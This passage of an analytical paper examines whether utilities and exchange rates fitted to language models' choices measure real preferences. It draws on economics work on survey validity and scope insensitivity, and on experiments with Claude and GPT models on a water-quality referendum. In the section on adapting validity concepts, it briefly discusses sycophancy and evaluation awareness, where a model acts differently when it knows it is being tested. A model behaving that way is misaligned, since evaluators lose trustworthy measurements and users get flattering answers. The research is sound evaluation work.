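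Ariely and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked 53 students a question that mentioned either 10 cents or a dollar, then had them bid against one another for payments to hear the unpleasant sound. Over nine rounds, bids within each group of students moved closer together, but the two conditions did not converge. Students who had seen the low figure asked for 67 cents on average to hear a minute of sound, and those who had seen the high figure asked for $2.11. The bidding had led each group to agree on its own arbitrary price. Nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice, though, and Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences in unfamiliar situations and experience can stabilise them.

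It is unclear what would count as practice for a language model. In the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, the model began every question afresh, so it couldn't learn from earlier ones. Training supplies feedback, but much of it concerns which answers people find acceptable. Written reasoning may be a closer equivalent. Mazeika and colleagues remark that reasoning brought exchange rates nearer to one to one. This fits Plott's view if the reasoning uncovered a preference that quick answers had obscured, but it also fits Slovic's if the new procedure produced a new preference. Only Plott's view predicts that different ways of reasoning at length should lead a model to similar rates.

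### What coherence can establish about a model

Ariely and colleagues' explanation of human consistency doesn't carry over directly to models, which had no earlier answers to remember. But models can be consistent without memory, because the same trained parameters produce every answer, and a rule stored in them can apply to every question. The rest of the prompt is also the same each time. If its wording biases the answers, it may bias all of them, and the utilities will fit the answers just as well.

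Any stable score yields transitive choices, so a good fit doesn't show whether the score reflects a preference about the outcome, an attitude to the words, a rule of thumb such as favouring whichever group sounds disadvantaged, or a habit that appears only when the model has to answer with one letter.

Some of the other evidence is as consistent with an attitude as with a value. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a large model's choices from its activations as it read each outcome separately. Kahneman and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect this, since it holds that people evaluate things one at a time.

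Exchange rates are more exposed to this problem than rankings. Kahneman and colleagues found that when people do notice quantity, they tend to add it to their feeling about the thing, as an extra point in its favour. In one set of unpublished experiments, the appeal of a species and the size of its decline contributed almost perfectly additively to both ratings and donations. Imagine a model that works this way with lives, so that its score for saving N people is

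score = liking for the group + a ln N.

This has the same form as the curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, so the fit would be excellent. Suppose that the model's liking for group J exceeds its liking for group I by 0.5. If a is 0.5, the implied rate is exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7 lives in I for one in J. If the model is less sensitive to numbers and a is 0.1, the rate is exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The model likes J no more than before, but its neglect of quantity makes a mild difference in liking look like an enormous difference in the value of a life. You can't tell from the curve alone whether this has happened, because a model that really valued lives at 148 to 1 could produce the same curve.

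The lottery results are harder for a sceptic to explain. An expected-utility rule multiplies the value of a prize by its probability, and there is no obvious reason for a model that only expresses attitudes to do this. A model that added its attitude to the prize and its attitude to the odds could come close to expected utility over a narrow range of gambles, but not over a wide one. The average error of about 0.3 in the best models leaves some room for this additive rule.

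### One ordering or several

The argument so far has assumed that each outcome has one score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) questioned that assumption with seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. The study used four tasks of 50 items each. Models picked the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on such dilemmas), the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings, with random letters as labels.

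Noise alone can make a model look inconsistent, so the researchers needed a stricter standard than the absence of cycles. They used strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

P(x ≻ z) ≥ max[P(x ≻ y), P(y ≻ z)].

In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more than a single ordering with uniform noise could explain. Holding the wording and the order of presentation fixed did not remove the excess.

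That result is less damaging to the Thurstonian fit than it appears. Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 3.875. The Thurstonian model then predicts that x is chosen over y 84 per cent of the time and y over z 52 per cent of the time, but x over z only 62 per cent of the time. These choices break the rule even though they all come from one ordering of mean utilities.

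However, unequal noise can't produce a true cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found at least one. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their explanation comes from the theory of voting. Imagine three voters who rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that follows a different ordering on different occasions could produce the same cycle. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture:

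P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)Λ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

The model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. In that ordering, item i has the score θᵢₖ, and αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and picks at random. Λ is the logistic function from the logit. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ), which equals 1 if a model always uses the same ordering and 2 if it divides its answers equally between two.

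For the Moral Machine, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 in DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 in human answers. The main human ordering, with 59 per cent of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the main human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

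To check whether the extra orderings did more than fit noise, the team used the mixture to predict choices in pairs left out of the fitting. It matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains, which the paper plots but doesn't give as numbers, were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet the mixture fitted several orderings to five of the seven models for jokes and to four for cities. Finding more than one ordering is therefore weak evidence that the extra orderings reflect more than noise, unless they also improve prediction. The mixture also doesn't account for all the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the Moral Machine violated transitivity more than chance would explain, although the mixture gave it only one ordering.

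A model can also produce several orderings without having several sets of values. When ranking US cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Population is a matter of fact, so the model was presumably confused. Chawla and colleagues interpret the moral orderings as competing values and the factual ones as confusion, but the statistical pattern is the same in both, and they acknowledge having no independent check on what the orderings represent.

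If models do switch between orderings, measurements of how strongly they prefer one option to another could be considerably wrong. A model might strongly prefer x under an ordering it uses three quarters of the time, and strongly prefer y under the ordering it uses the rest of the time. The evaluator would see x chosen 75 per cent of the time and report a mild preference, which the model never expresses under either ordering. The figure would measure how often the model uses each ordering rather than how much better it considers x.

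### When a summary is enough

Defenders of fitted utilities can accept much of this. In economics, a utility function is usually a compact description of choices, and it doesn't have to match any quantity in the chooser's head. Ariely and colleagues acknowledge that ordinal utility assumes only consistent behaviour, and that it may represent people's choices correctly in narrow circumstances. On this view, a summary of GPT-4o's choices only has to predict them, whether they come from values, attitudes or rules of thumb, and the fitted utilities predict its held-out choices well.

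Such a summary is weaker evidence of preferences if something else could also have produced it. Ariely and colleagues recall a 1962 argument by the economist Gary Becker that even random shoppers buy less when prices rise. A shopper with $60 who picks any affordable quantity at random will buy 15 units on average at $2 each, but only 10 at $3. The demand curve slopes downwards although the shopper has no preference about quantity. Forced choices are a harder test, because random answers don't produce a ranking that predicts new choices.

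The defenders' reply supports predictions about more questions of the same kind. It gives much less support to predictions about what the model will do in a different setting, or to the claim that a model values one life ten times as much as another, which depends on the size of the gaps between utilities. Kahneman and colleagues suggest a more limited claim that specifies who likes which description of an object, how much, and in what context. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that would mean reporting separate values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", each under a stated prompt, and no value for the people themselves.

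## The case for testing validity without a true answer

Reporting a separate value for each phrase is cautious, but it gives evaluators no way to tell a good measurement from a bad one. A third group of economists thinks evaluators can tell them apart, even though nobody will ever observe the true value. These economists accept that many surveys fail, but they don't conclude that respondents have no preferences. They work out what patterns answers should show if they reflect a preference, then check whether a particular set of answers shows those patterns.

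### How the approach developed

In their 1989 book *Using Surveys to Value Public Goods*, Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson judged contingent valuation by two standards from the social sciences, reliability and validity. Nobody can observe willingness to pay (WTP) directly, because it is the payment that would leave a person indifferent between paying for the good and going without it, and indifference is a state of mind. Psychologists face a similar problem when they assess an IQ test, since they can't observe intelligence directly.

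Three papers in one 2012 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* assessed the evidence on stated-preference surveys. Hausman called the method hopeless. Carson replied that research had either answered the main criticisms or traced them to behaviour also seen in markets. For example, people demand more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, but the gap is similar in surveys and in real transactions. In *From Exxon to BP*, Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) offered criteria for judging validity so that readers could weigh the question for themselves.

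Bishop and Boyle (2018) built such criteria into a general method for judging accuracy in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*. They applied it to contingent valuation and to the travel-cost method, which infers the value of a site from what visitors spend to reach it. They found contingent valuation accurate enough to support policy and litigation. Travel-cost studies had faced less scrutiny, and Bishop and Boyle knew of only one that compared its estimates with values from a simulated market. They suspected that economists had become complacent because they trusted data on behaviour.

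Alexander and Kling brought the framework to language models in October 2026. Catherine Kling co-wrote the 2012 review, as well as the water-quality survey that the pair gave to the models, so the proposal comes from within the field of stated-preference research. Other researchers had already treated AI evaluation as a measurement problem, but mostly for benchmarks that have an answer key.

### Noise and bias

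Bishop and Boyle begin with a simple equation:

true WTP = estimated WTP + r + m.

Here r is the random error from sampling, and m is the error from the method and how researchers apply it. Reliability concerns how widely the estimates scatter, while validity concerns bias, which is present when m does not average to zero over many repetitions. Bishop and Boyle compare the researcher to an archer, whose arrows can land in a tight group and still miss the bull's-eye.

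With language models, r is easy to reduce by drawing more answers. If a model votes yes half the time at some tax, the share of yes votes in ten draws has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 0.16. A thousand draws would reduce this to about 0.016. But more draws would not reduce the bias from a model's tendency to answer yes.

Economists also check reliability by repeating a survey later. The result can be hard to interpret, because preferences and incomes change. Loureiro and Loomis found that in 2006 people in Spain placed a higher value on the effects of an oil spill than they did in 2009, and attributed the fall to the recession. When the survey is repeated on a language model, the model itself may have changed. Alexander and Kling could access Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra only through undated names, which a developer can later reassign to a newer version. Noise also complicates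 the comparison, because two very imprecise estimates can differ widely without the difference being statistically significant.

### Indirect evidence of validity

Nobody can observe m, so evidence about bias has to be indirect. Content validity is how well the question and procedures suit what researchers want to measure. Carson would first check whether a survey presents a credible policy, gives people enough information to decide, and makes the consequences clear. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire was 39 pages long, with another 14 pages of maps and photographs.

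Adapting a human survey for a model can change what it measures. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) built a benchmark from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's attitudes. In pilot tests, models could not reliably distribute probabilities over the survey's ten-point scales, so the benchmark uses broader positive and negative categories. The resulting answers are more reliable but give less information about how strongly a model leans one way.

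Construct validity has two parts. Theoretical validity means that answers change as theory predicts, so fewer people should vote yes as the cost rises. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same value agree. In a 1996 analysis of 83 studies, Carson and his co-authors compared contingent valuation with estimates based on behaviour. On average, the survey values were 0.89 times the behavioural estimates, and the correlation between the two was 0.78. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods could be biased in the same direction. Carson also noticed that published ratios tended to be either close to one or very large, as though economists on each side had published the comparisons they expected to find.

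Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that researchers have reason to trust more, such as real payments. Bishop and Boyle consider such agreement the strongest evidence of validity, but they dispute whether researchers can learn much about well-designed surveys from experiments that find hypothetical bias.

Theoretical and criterion validity can conflict. A survey in which people demand more to give up a good than they would pay for it departs from the simplest economic theory but matches what people do with real money. Evaluators therefore have to decide what a model's answers are for, because a model meant to imitate a person should reproduce this gap in prices, while one meant to give advice may have good reason to avoid it.

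### Translating the framework for models

Alexander and Kling adapt seven concepts. Their experiment covers some of them and leaves others for later work.

| Concept | Question for an evaluator | Treatment in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the intended question, and could the model be recalling a published study? | Published wording, with the name of the water-quality scale removed |
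| Theoretical validity | Do answers respond to what should matter and ignore what shouldn't? | Tests of cost, scope and income |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods agree? | Two estimators, two question formats and human estimates |
| Criterion validity | Does the model act in line with its answers? | None, because the model never pays |
| Reliability | Do results hold across draws, reruns and versions? | Ten draws per question |
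| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward the model for telling users what they want to hear? | Referendum format, with no test of its effect |
| Consequentiality | Does the model answer differently when it believes the stakes are real? | None |

Theoretical validity is the easiest to apply to language models, because it requires only predictions about what should change an answer. Criterion validity, incentive compatibility and consequentiality are harder to adapt, because they depend on the respondent having something to gain or lose. Alexander and Kling connect incentive compatibility with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They connect consequentiality with evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

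Sycophancy in language models is only loosely comparable to dishonest answers in surveys. The referendum format works on people because it gives them no reason to vote dishonestly, but a sycophantic model has probably learned during training that people reward agreement. Changing the question doesn't undo that training, so the referendum format gives no similar assurance that a model will answer truthfully. Evaluators would have to test whether the model's answers change when the prompt hints at what the user hopes to hear.

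No single test settles whether a measurement is valid. Bishop and Boyle compare content, construct and criterion validity to the three legs of a stool, and *Measuring the Machine* also treats validity as an argument built from several kinds of evidence. But this framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Bishop and Boyle acknowledge that people apply different standards, which helps explain why Carson and Hausman reached opposite conclusions from much the same literature.

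### Why an adviser can be wrong

When a person values a larger good below a smaller one, the answer might be a mistake or reflect a real preference. Carson gives the example of someone who would welcome a few more wolves but not many more. He adds that voters may doubt whether a government can deliver a very large project.

Alexander and Kling avoid much of this ambiguity by having the model advise a household. Suppose the model recommends voting yes on a small clean-up at $1,000 a year, but no on a larger clean-up that includes the small one, at the same price. As long as the household doesn't object to cleaner water, no difference in taste or income can justify this advice.

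The argument is weaker when the larger plan is also harder to carry out. An adviser might reasonably doubt that a programme covering an enormous area would work, just as Carson's voters might. Survey researchers usually ask follow-up questions to check whether people believed the scenario. Written reasoning could show this for a model, but Alexander and Kling report only the votes.

The experiment shows how evaluators could test the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured. It can't confirm those utilities, because they concern a model's own preferences and the models in the experiment were giving advice.

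### The water-quality referendum

In the original survey, published in 2023, Vossler and colleagues asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on policies that would improve water quality in return for an annual household tax for five years. The survey describes water quality on a scale from Level 1, the natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, illustrated cards showed respondents the river's condition at each level, with icons for suitable activities such as swimming and fishing. Alexander and Kling reproduced the level labels, the policy summary and the referendum question, so the models probably had less information than the human respondents.

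The policies offered three kinds of improvement: raising every area by one level, raising every area below Level 2 to Level 2, and raising every area below Level 3 to Level 3. Level 2 is cleaner than Level 3, so the "minimum Level 2" policy delivers everything that "minimum Level 3" does and more.

Each improvement applied to one of three regions: the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the full study region, which is about 25 times larger and includes the home. This made nine scenarios. Alexander and Kling posed each one at ten annual taxes from $20 to $3,000 and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. They drew ten answers to every combination from each of six models, for a total of 16,200 votes, and could read all but two. The models could reason freely before voting.

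Anthropic's models were Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's were GPT-5.6 Terra and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An exploratory first round, on 19 and 20 September 2026, covered the two watersheds at an income of $75,000. A second round, a week later, covered everything else. Before the second round, Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions about income and the full region in a version-control system, which dates each change. They did not do this for the other tests.

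To score willingness to pay (WTP), they found the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the ten votes were yes. If at least half were still yes at $3,000, they knew only that WTP was above $3,000. They did not score comparisons in which both values were above $3,000. They also fitted the logit to the same votes and calculated α/β.

### Which models passed

Yes votes should fall as the tax rises. Bishop and Boyle know of few human surveys, if any, that fail this test, but two of the six models failed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at $3,000, which is 4 per cent of a $75,000 income. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax for the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own. Only the newest models generally produced clear demand curves. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet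 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8 per cent of the time.

The other tests compared WTP between scenarios:

- Minimum Level 2 should be worth at least as much as minimum Level 3. The only violation came from Claude Haiku 4.5 at the lowest income, and it was small enough to be noise.
- An improvement should be worth less in a distant watershed than in the household's own. This held in all 33 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score.
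- An improvement should not lose value when it extends from the home watershed to the full region. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every scored comparison, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight between them.
- WTP should rise with income. It never fell in 69 scored comparisons.

Some of these passes mean little. In 21 of the 54 possible comparisons between the near and distant watersheds, both values were above $3,000. Where only the nearer value was above that limit, the model passed automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could pass this way by voting yes to everything in the home watershed, which is poor evidence that it weighed distance sensibly. Many values at the $200,000 income were also above the limit, which made the income test easier to pass.

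The regional test was the most informative, because it separated models that looked similar on the others. It was also lenient, since a model could pass by assigning the same value to the home watershed and to an area 25 times larger. The scoring rule can also miss a small fall in value, because it records only which of ten taxes first loses a majority. The logit estimates for Claude Sonnet 5 at $75,000 are slightly lower for the full region than for the home watershed on two of the three improvements, though the differences aren't statistically significant.

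### Where the measures disagreed

The scoring rule and the logit mostly led to the same conclusions, but this is weak evidence of convergence because both use the same votes. Both measures showed one clear failure. At an income of $35,000, the logit estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5's votes put the value of minimum Level 3 at $1,620 for the home watershed but only $919 for the whole region.

Changing the format of the question produced much larger disagreements. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models to name the highest tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 across the nine scenarios. Yet in the referendum it recommended a yes vote at $3,000 for a household with a lower income, so its advice can't be right in both formats.

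People also give higher values in yes-or-no votes than in open-ended questions. In a 1998 study of water flows in the Grand Canyon, Welsh and Poe estimated a value of $91 from votes and $32 from open-ended answers. Carson argues that such gaps are expected because each format gives people different reasons to distort their answers. That defence doesn't obviously apply to a model, which has no money at stake. If a model shows the same gap, it may have learned the human pattern from text, or it may tend to say yes.

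Open-ended answers also depended on whether the model could reason first. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o could reason before naming a figure, their answers were 2.8 and 2.3 times as high as when they gave only a dollar amount. Mazeika had reported that reasoning also changed exchange rates, so a value estimated from immediate answers may not apply when a model can reason first.

The newest models' answers differed from people's mainly in the amounts. The table gives estimated annual WTP at a household income of $75,000, about the average in the human survey.

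| Improvement and region | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, home watershed | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| Minimum Level 2, home watershed | $492 | $1,808 | Over $3,000 |
| Minimum Level 3, home watershed | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| One level, distant watershed | $165 | $462 | $925 |
| Minimum Level 2, distant watershed | $225 | $651 | $801 |
| Minimum Level 3, distant watershed | $95 | $485 | $541 |
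| One level, full region | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |
| Minimum Level 2, full region | $463 | $1,753 | Over $3,000 |
| Minimum Level 3, full region | $207 | $1,058 | $1,747 |

On average, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 5 are about four times the human estimates, and those for GPT-5.6 Terra are about six times. But the rankings are similar. The figures imply a rank correlation with the human estimates of 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 0.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

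The human estimates are also slightly lower for the full region than for the home watershed, for all three improvements. Respondents therefore placed little or no extra value on improving an area many times larger. This doesn't show that they made a mistake, because the differences are within sampling error and their own watersheds varied in size. But a model could match people's estimates and still respond poorly to scale.

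Income affected the models' WTP more than it affects people's. Between $35,000 and $75,000, the two newest models had estimated income elasticities of 1.0 to 2.2, meaning a 1 per cent rise in income raised WTP by 1.0 to 2.2 per cent. Human studies usually find elasticities well below 1. Over that range, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise WTP by about half, while one of 2.2 would multiply it by more than five. Theory predicts only that WTP rises with income, so the models still passed the income test.

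### How much a pass proves

The comparisons between scenarios can't show whether the overall level of WTP is right. A model could pass all of these tests with values ten times too high, because multiplying every value by ten would still leave minimum Level 2 worth more than minimum Level 3, the home watershed worth more than the distant one, and WTP rising with income. Evidence about the level has to come from other tests, such as the comparisons with people and with open-ended answers, where the models did worst.

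A tendency to say yes could explain part of the high level. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling have not yet tested the reverse order, though they plan to. In the logit, a fixed bias b towards yes changes the estimate from α/β to (α + b)/β. In the earlier example, where α is 3 and β is 0.002, a bias of 1 raises WTP from $1,500 to $2,000. It would add the same $500 to any other policy with the same β, so their order would not change, but the amounts would be too high.

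A model could also pass every theoretical test in the experiment by applying a simple formula, without any reasoning about rivers. For example, it could recommend paying up to 2 per cent of income to improve the home watershed or the full region, half as much for a distant watershed, and a quarter more for minimum Level 2. A household on $75,000 would then pay up to $1,500 for most improvements near home and $750 for most of those far away. This formula implies an income elasticity of exactly 1, and the newest models' elasticities were sometimes higher, but a slightly more elaborate formula could fit them.

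Models' training data may also include the economics literature, which describes how a well-behaved respondent answers. Removing the scale's name makes it harder for a model to recognise this particular survey, but doesn't remove any general knowledge that demand curves slope down. That knowledge is useful in an adviser, but it becomes a problem if an evaluator treats the resulting consistency as evidence of the model's own values.

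The timing of the votes is a smaller source of uncertainty. At $75,000, the votes on individual watersheds came from the first round and the votes on the full region came from the second, so an unannounced model update between rounds could have affected the comparison for the two newest models. But the comparisons at $35,000 used only second-round votes and had the same results, so an update probably doesn't explain why those two models passed.

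A failed validity test is easier to interpret than a passed one. When Claude Haiku 4.5 votes yes at every tax, its answers can't yield a usable WTP, whatever the true value may be. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities have avoided such a basic failure, since GPT-4o's choices predict one another well and remain broadly stable when the wording changes. Similar tests could check that a model prefers saving more lives to fewer in every country, but models that trade lives between countries at 10 to 1 and at 2 to 1 could both pass.

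## Do the valuations respond to quantity?

A model can prefer saving more lives to fewer in every country and still respond far too weakly to the number of lives. Economists found this problem in surveys of people long before anyone fitted utilities to a language model. A scope test checks whether respondents value a larger amount of a good more than a smaller amount. The most famous failure came from a survey about protecting birds from ponds of waste oil.

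### The bird study

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey about migratory waterfowl that die when they land in waste-oil ponds. Exxon funded the study as it prepared for litigation over the Exxon Valdez spill. The questionnaire described a plan to protect the birds by covering the ponds with wire nets, which households would pay for through higher prices. In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta each read one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. They then wrote down the most they would pay.

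The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups, and the team found no significant difference between them. Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test.

These averages are imprecise. The team discarded 29 per cent of the answers, including protests and implausibly large sums, and the rest still ranged from $0 to $1,550. Each average has a sampling error of roughly $10, which could hide a modest response to quantity. But if people had offered even twice as much for 100 times as many birds, the difference would have been obvious.

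Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the questionnaire. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, pointed out that it also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Respondents who noticed the percentages would have seen little difference between the first two. Carson also objected to the use of a quick survey of mostly young shoppers and to the influence of a few very large answers. When he excluded those answers, WTP rose by about $8.50 for each additional 1% of the population saved, from a base of about $47. But the trimmed averages still did not rise steadily with the number of birds, and Carson accepted that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

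Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The average valuations, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, so they rose with the number of birds. But the sample was small, and even without those two answers, 100 times as many birds raised the average by only 64 per cent.

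### What other surveys found

Carson listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and gave significantly different answers. In 19 of them, much of the value probably came from people who would never use the good. He knew of only a handful of clear failures and blamed them mostly on small samples and poor surveys. Carson also cites a meta-analysis by Smith and Osborne, which found that the values people put on improvements in national park visibility varied systematically with the size of the improvement.

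This is good evidence that survey respondents don't always ignore quantity. It is weaker evidence about how often they do, because Carson was a leading defender of the method and was looking for studies that contradicted its critics.

Respondents can also have good reasons for answers that look insensitive to quantity. In one survey, people valued a plan to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms less than one to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they didn't believe the full plan would work. Carson gives the example of a survey about buying a habitat that shelters five endangered species, where one group is told that the purchase will protect only two. People in that group may reason that the same land will protect all five. A language model could make similar inferences, so an evaluator who asks it about saving a million people has to consider whether it treats the offer as believable.

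### Seeing one quantity or both

The bird study was an external test, in which separate groups each see one quantity. In an internal test, the same person values several quantities, and people almost always pass. Kahneman thought this proved little, since anyone who sees two quantities can keep their answers consistent by giving the larger one a larger value.

Carson replied with a survey about Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued three successive rises in the water level. They put a high value on the first rise and a higher one on the second, but very little on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. Their answers clearly depended on more than the amount of water. However, respondents saw all three levels, so we can't tell what they would have offered if they had seen only one.

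Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, argued in a 2010 foreword to Desvousges and colleagues' book that external tests require more of people than markets do, since shoppers can compare the alternatives before they buy. By then many researchers had moved to choice experiments, in which respondents choose between options with different quantities. These experiments tend to find a stronger response to scope, but Boyle cited evidence that they may overstate values by more than contingent valuation does.

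The forced choices that evaluators give language models resemble choice experiments. A prompt that offers 10 lives in one country or 100 in another shows both numbers at once, so it is closer to an internal scope test, which is easier to pass than an external one.

### How much response is enough?

Kahneman's first example of scope insensitivity came from a survey in Toronto. He reported that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50 per cent. Whether that is a failure depends on how large a difference one expected.

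A scope test checks only the direction of the response, and Carson argued that economic theory can't specify how large the response should be without strong extra assumptions. But the Arrow–Solow panel had said that "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" would make a survey unreliable, and economists have argued since then about what counts as inadequate. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, pointed out that a difference can be statistically significant and still be too small. They found only three studies that allowed them to judge its size. They also criticised a 2009 survey for a scope effect that was significant but, in their view, too weak. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who had run that survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misinterpreted it.

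Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposed measuring the response by its scope elasticity, the percentage change in WTP for a 1 per cent change in quantity. For a large change, an average elasticity is

E = ln(WTP₂/WTP₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁).

An elasticity of 1 means that WTP rises in proportion to quantity, and an elasticity of 0 means that it doesn't rise at all. The average elasticities from three studies, each described above or discussed by Carson, are very different.

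| Study | Change in quantity | Change in average WTP | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original study | 100 times as many | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, Schkade and Payne without the two largest answers | 100 times as many | $54 to $88 | 0.11 |
| Wilderness, from one area to all 57 | About 10 times the acreage | $29 to $79 | 0.44 |

The wilderness figures come from another study that Exxon sponsored, and critics of contingent valuation often cite it as a failure.

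Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, call scope elasticity perhaps the most promising approach to the problem. Whitehead used a simulation to find a likely range of elasticities, and every real estimate he examined fell within it. But that range depends on the shapes he assumed for the relationship between WTP and quantity, so it can't establish how much people ought to care about the second lake once they have the first.

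An elasticity below 1 is often reasonable, because a household may value a second clean lake less than the first and has a limited budget. These reasons apply less well to a model ranking outcomes in which people live or die. An evaluator who thinks every life counts equally, however many others are saved, would want the model's valuation to have an elasticity of 1.

### What a logarithmic curve can hide

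Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + b. If the slope a is positive, utility always rises with the number of lives N, so the curves pass a test of direction. But the response may still be weak, because each doubling of N adds a fixed amount of utility that may be tiny.

A close fit also does not rule out a weak response to quantity. If a model's utilities for a good did not change with quantity, they would lie along a horizontal line, and a logarithmic curve with a slope of zero would fit them perfectly. The team's cut-off for poor fits would therefore keep that good in the analysis.

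Evaluators can't calculate a scope elasticity directly from these utilities, because the zero point is arbitrary. If saving 10 lives has a utility of 0.5 and saving 100 has a utility of 1, utility appears to double. Adding 2 to every utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but utility then rises by 20 per cent, from 2.5 to 3. The curve doesn't supply a natural zero either, because ln N falls without limit as N approaches zero and so gives no value for saving nobody.

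The slope still matters a great deal for exchange rates. If the curves for countries I and J have the same slope, the exchange rate between lives in I and lives in J is

Nᵢ/Nⱼ = exp[(bⱼ − bᵢ)/a].

If the utility gap bⱼ − bᵢ is 0.5 and the combined noise, √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), is 1, the model saves one person in J rather than one in I with probability Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent of the time. This mild preference is the same in every row of the next table, and only the slope differs.

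| Slope a | How often the model should save 10 people over 1 in the same country | Lives in I that equal one in J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 148 |

If the utility gaps stay fixed, halving the slope squares the exchange rate, and doubling the slope reduces the rate to its square root. Doubling would therefore change GPT-4o's rate of 10 American lives to one Japanese life to about 3 to 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 7,000 to 1 between immigration agents and undocumented immigrants to about 84 to 1. The same group would still rank higher in each case.

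A shallow slope also makes the exchange rate more sensitive to small errors in the height of a curve. An error of 0.2 in one curve's height changes the exchange rate by a factor of 1.2 when the slope is 1, but by a factor of 2.2 when the slope is 0.25.

One can check the middle column of the table by asking a language model to choose between saving ten people and saving one in the same country. A capable model would presumably save the ten nearly every time. If it does so although its fitted slope is only 0.25, the Thurstonian model's estimate of the noise is wrong. The Thurstonian model assumes that the noise in each outcome is independent, but two outcomes from the same country may share much of their noise, which cancels when the language model compares them. Comparisons within a country could then make a language model look very sensitive to numbers without showing how it weighs numbers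 against nationality.

### Weak response or noisy choices?

A shallow slope does not prove that a model neglects quantity, because noise can flatten the curve too. To see the difference, suppose that a model values saving N lives at vNᵏ, where v is the value of saving one person and k is the scope elasticity. Suppose also that it compares the logarithms of these values, with noise of size s. Measured in units of that noise, its utility is

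U(N) = (k/s) ln N + (ln v)/s.

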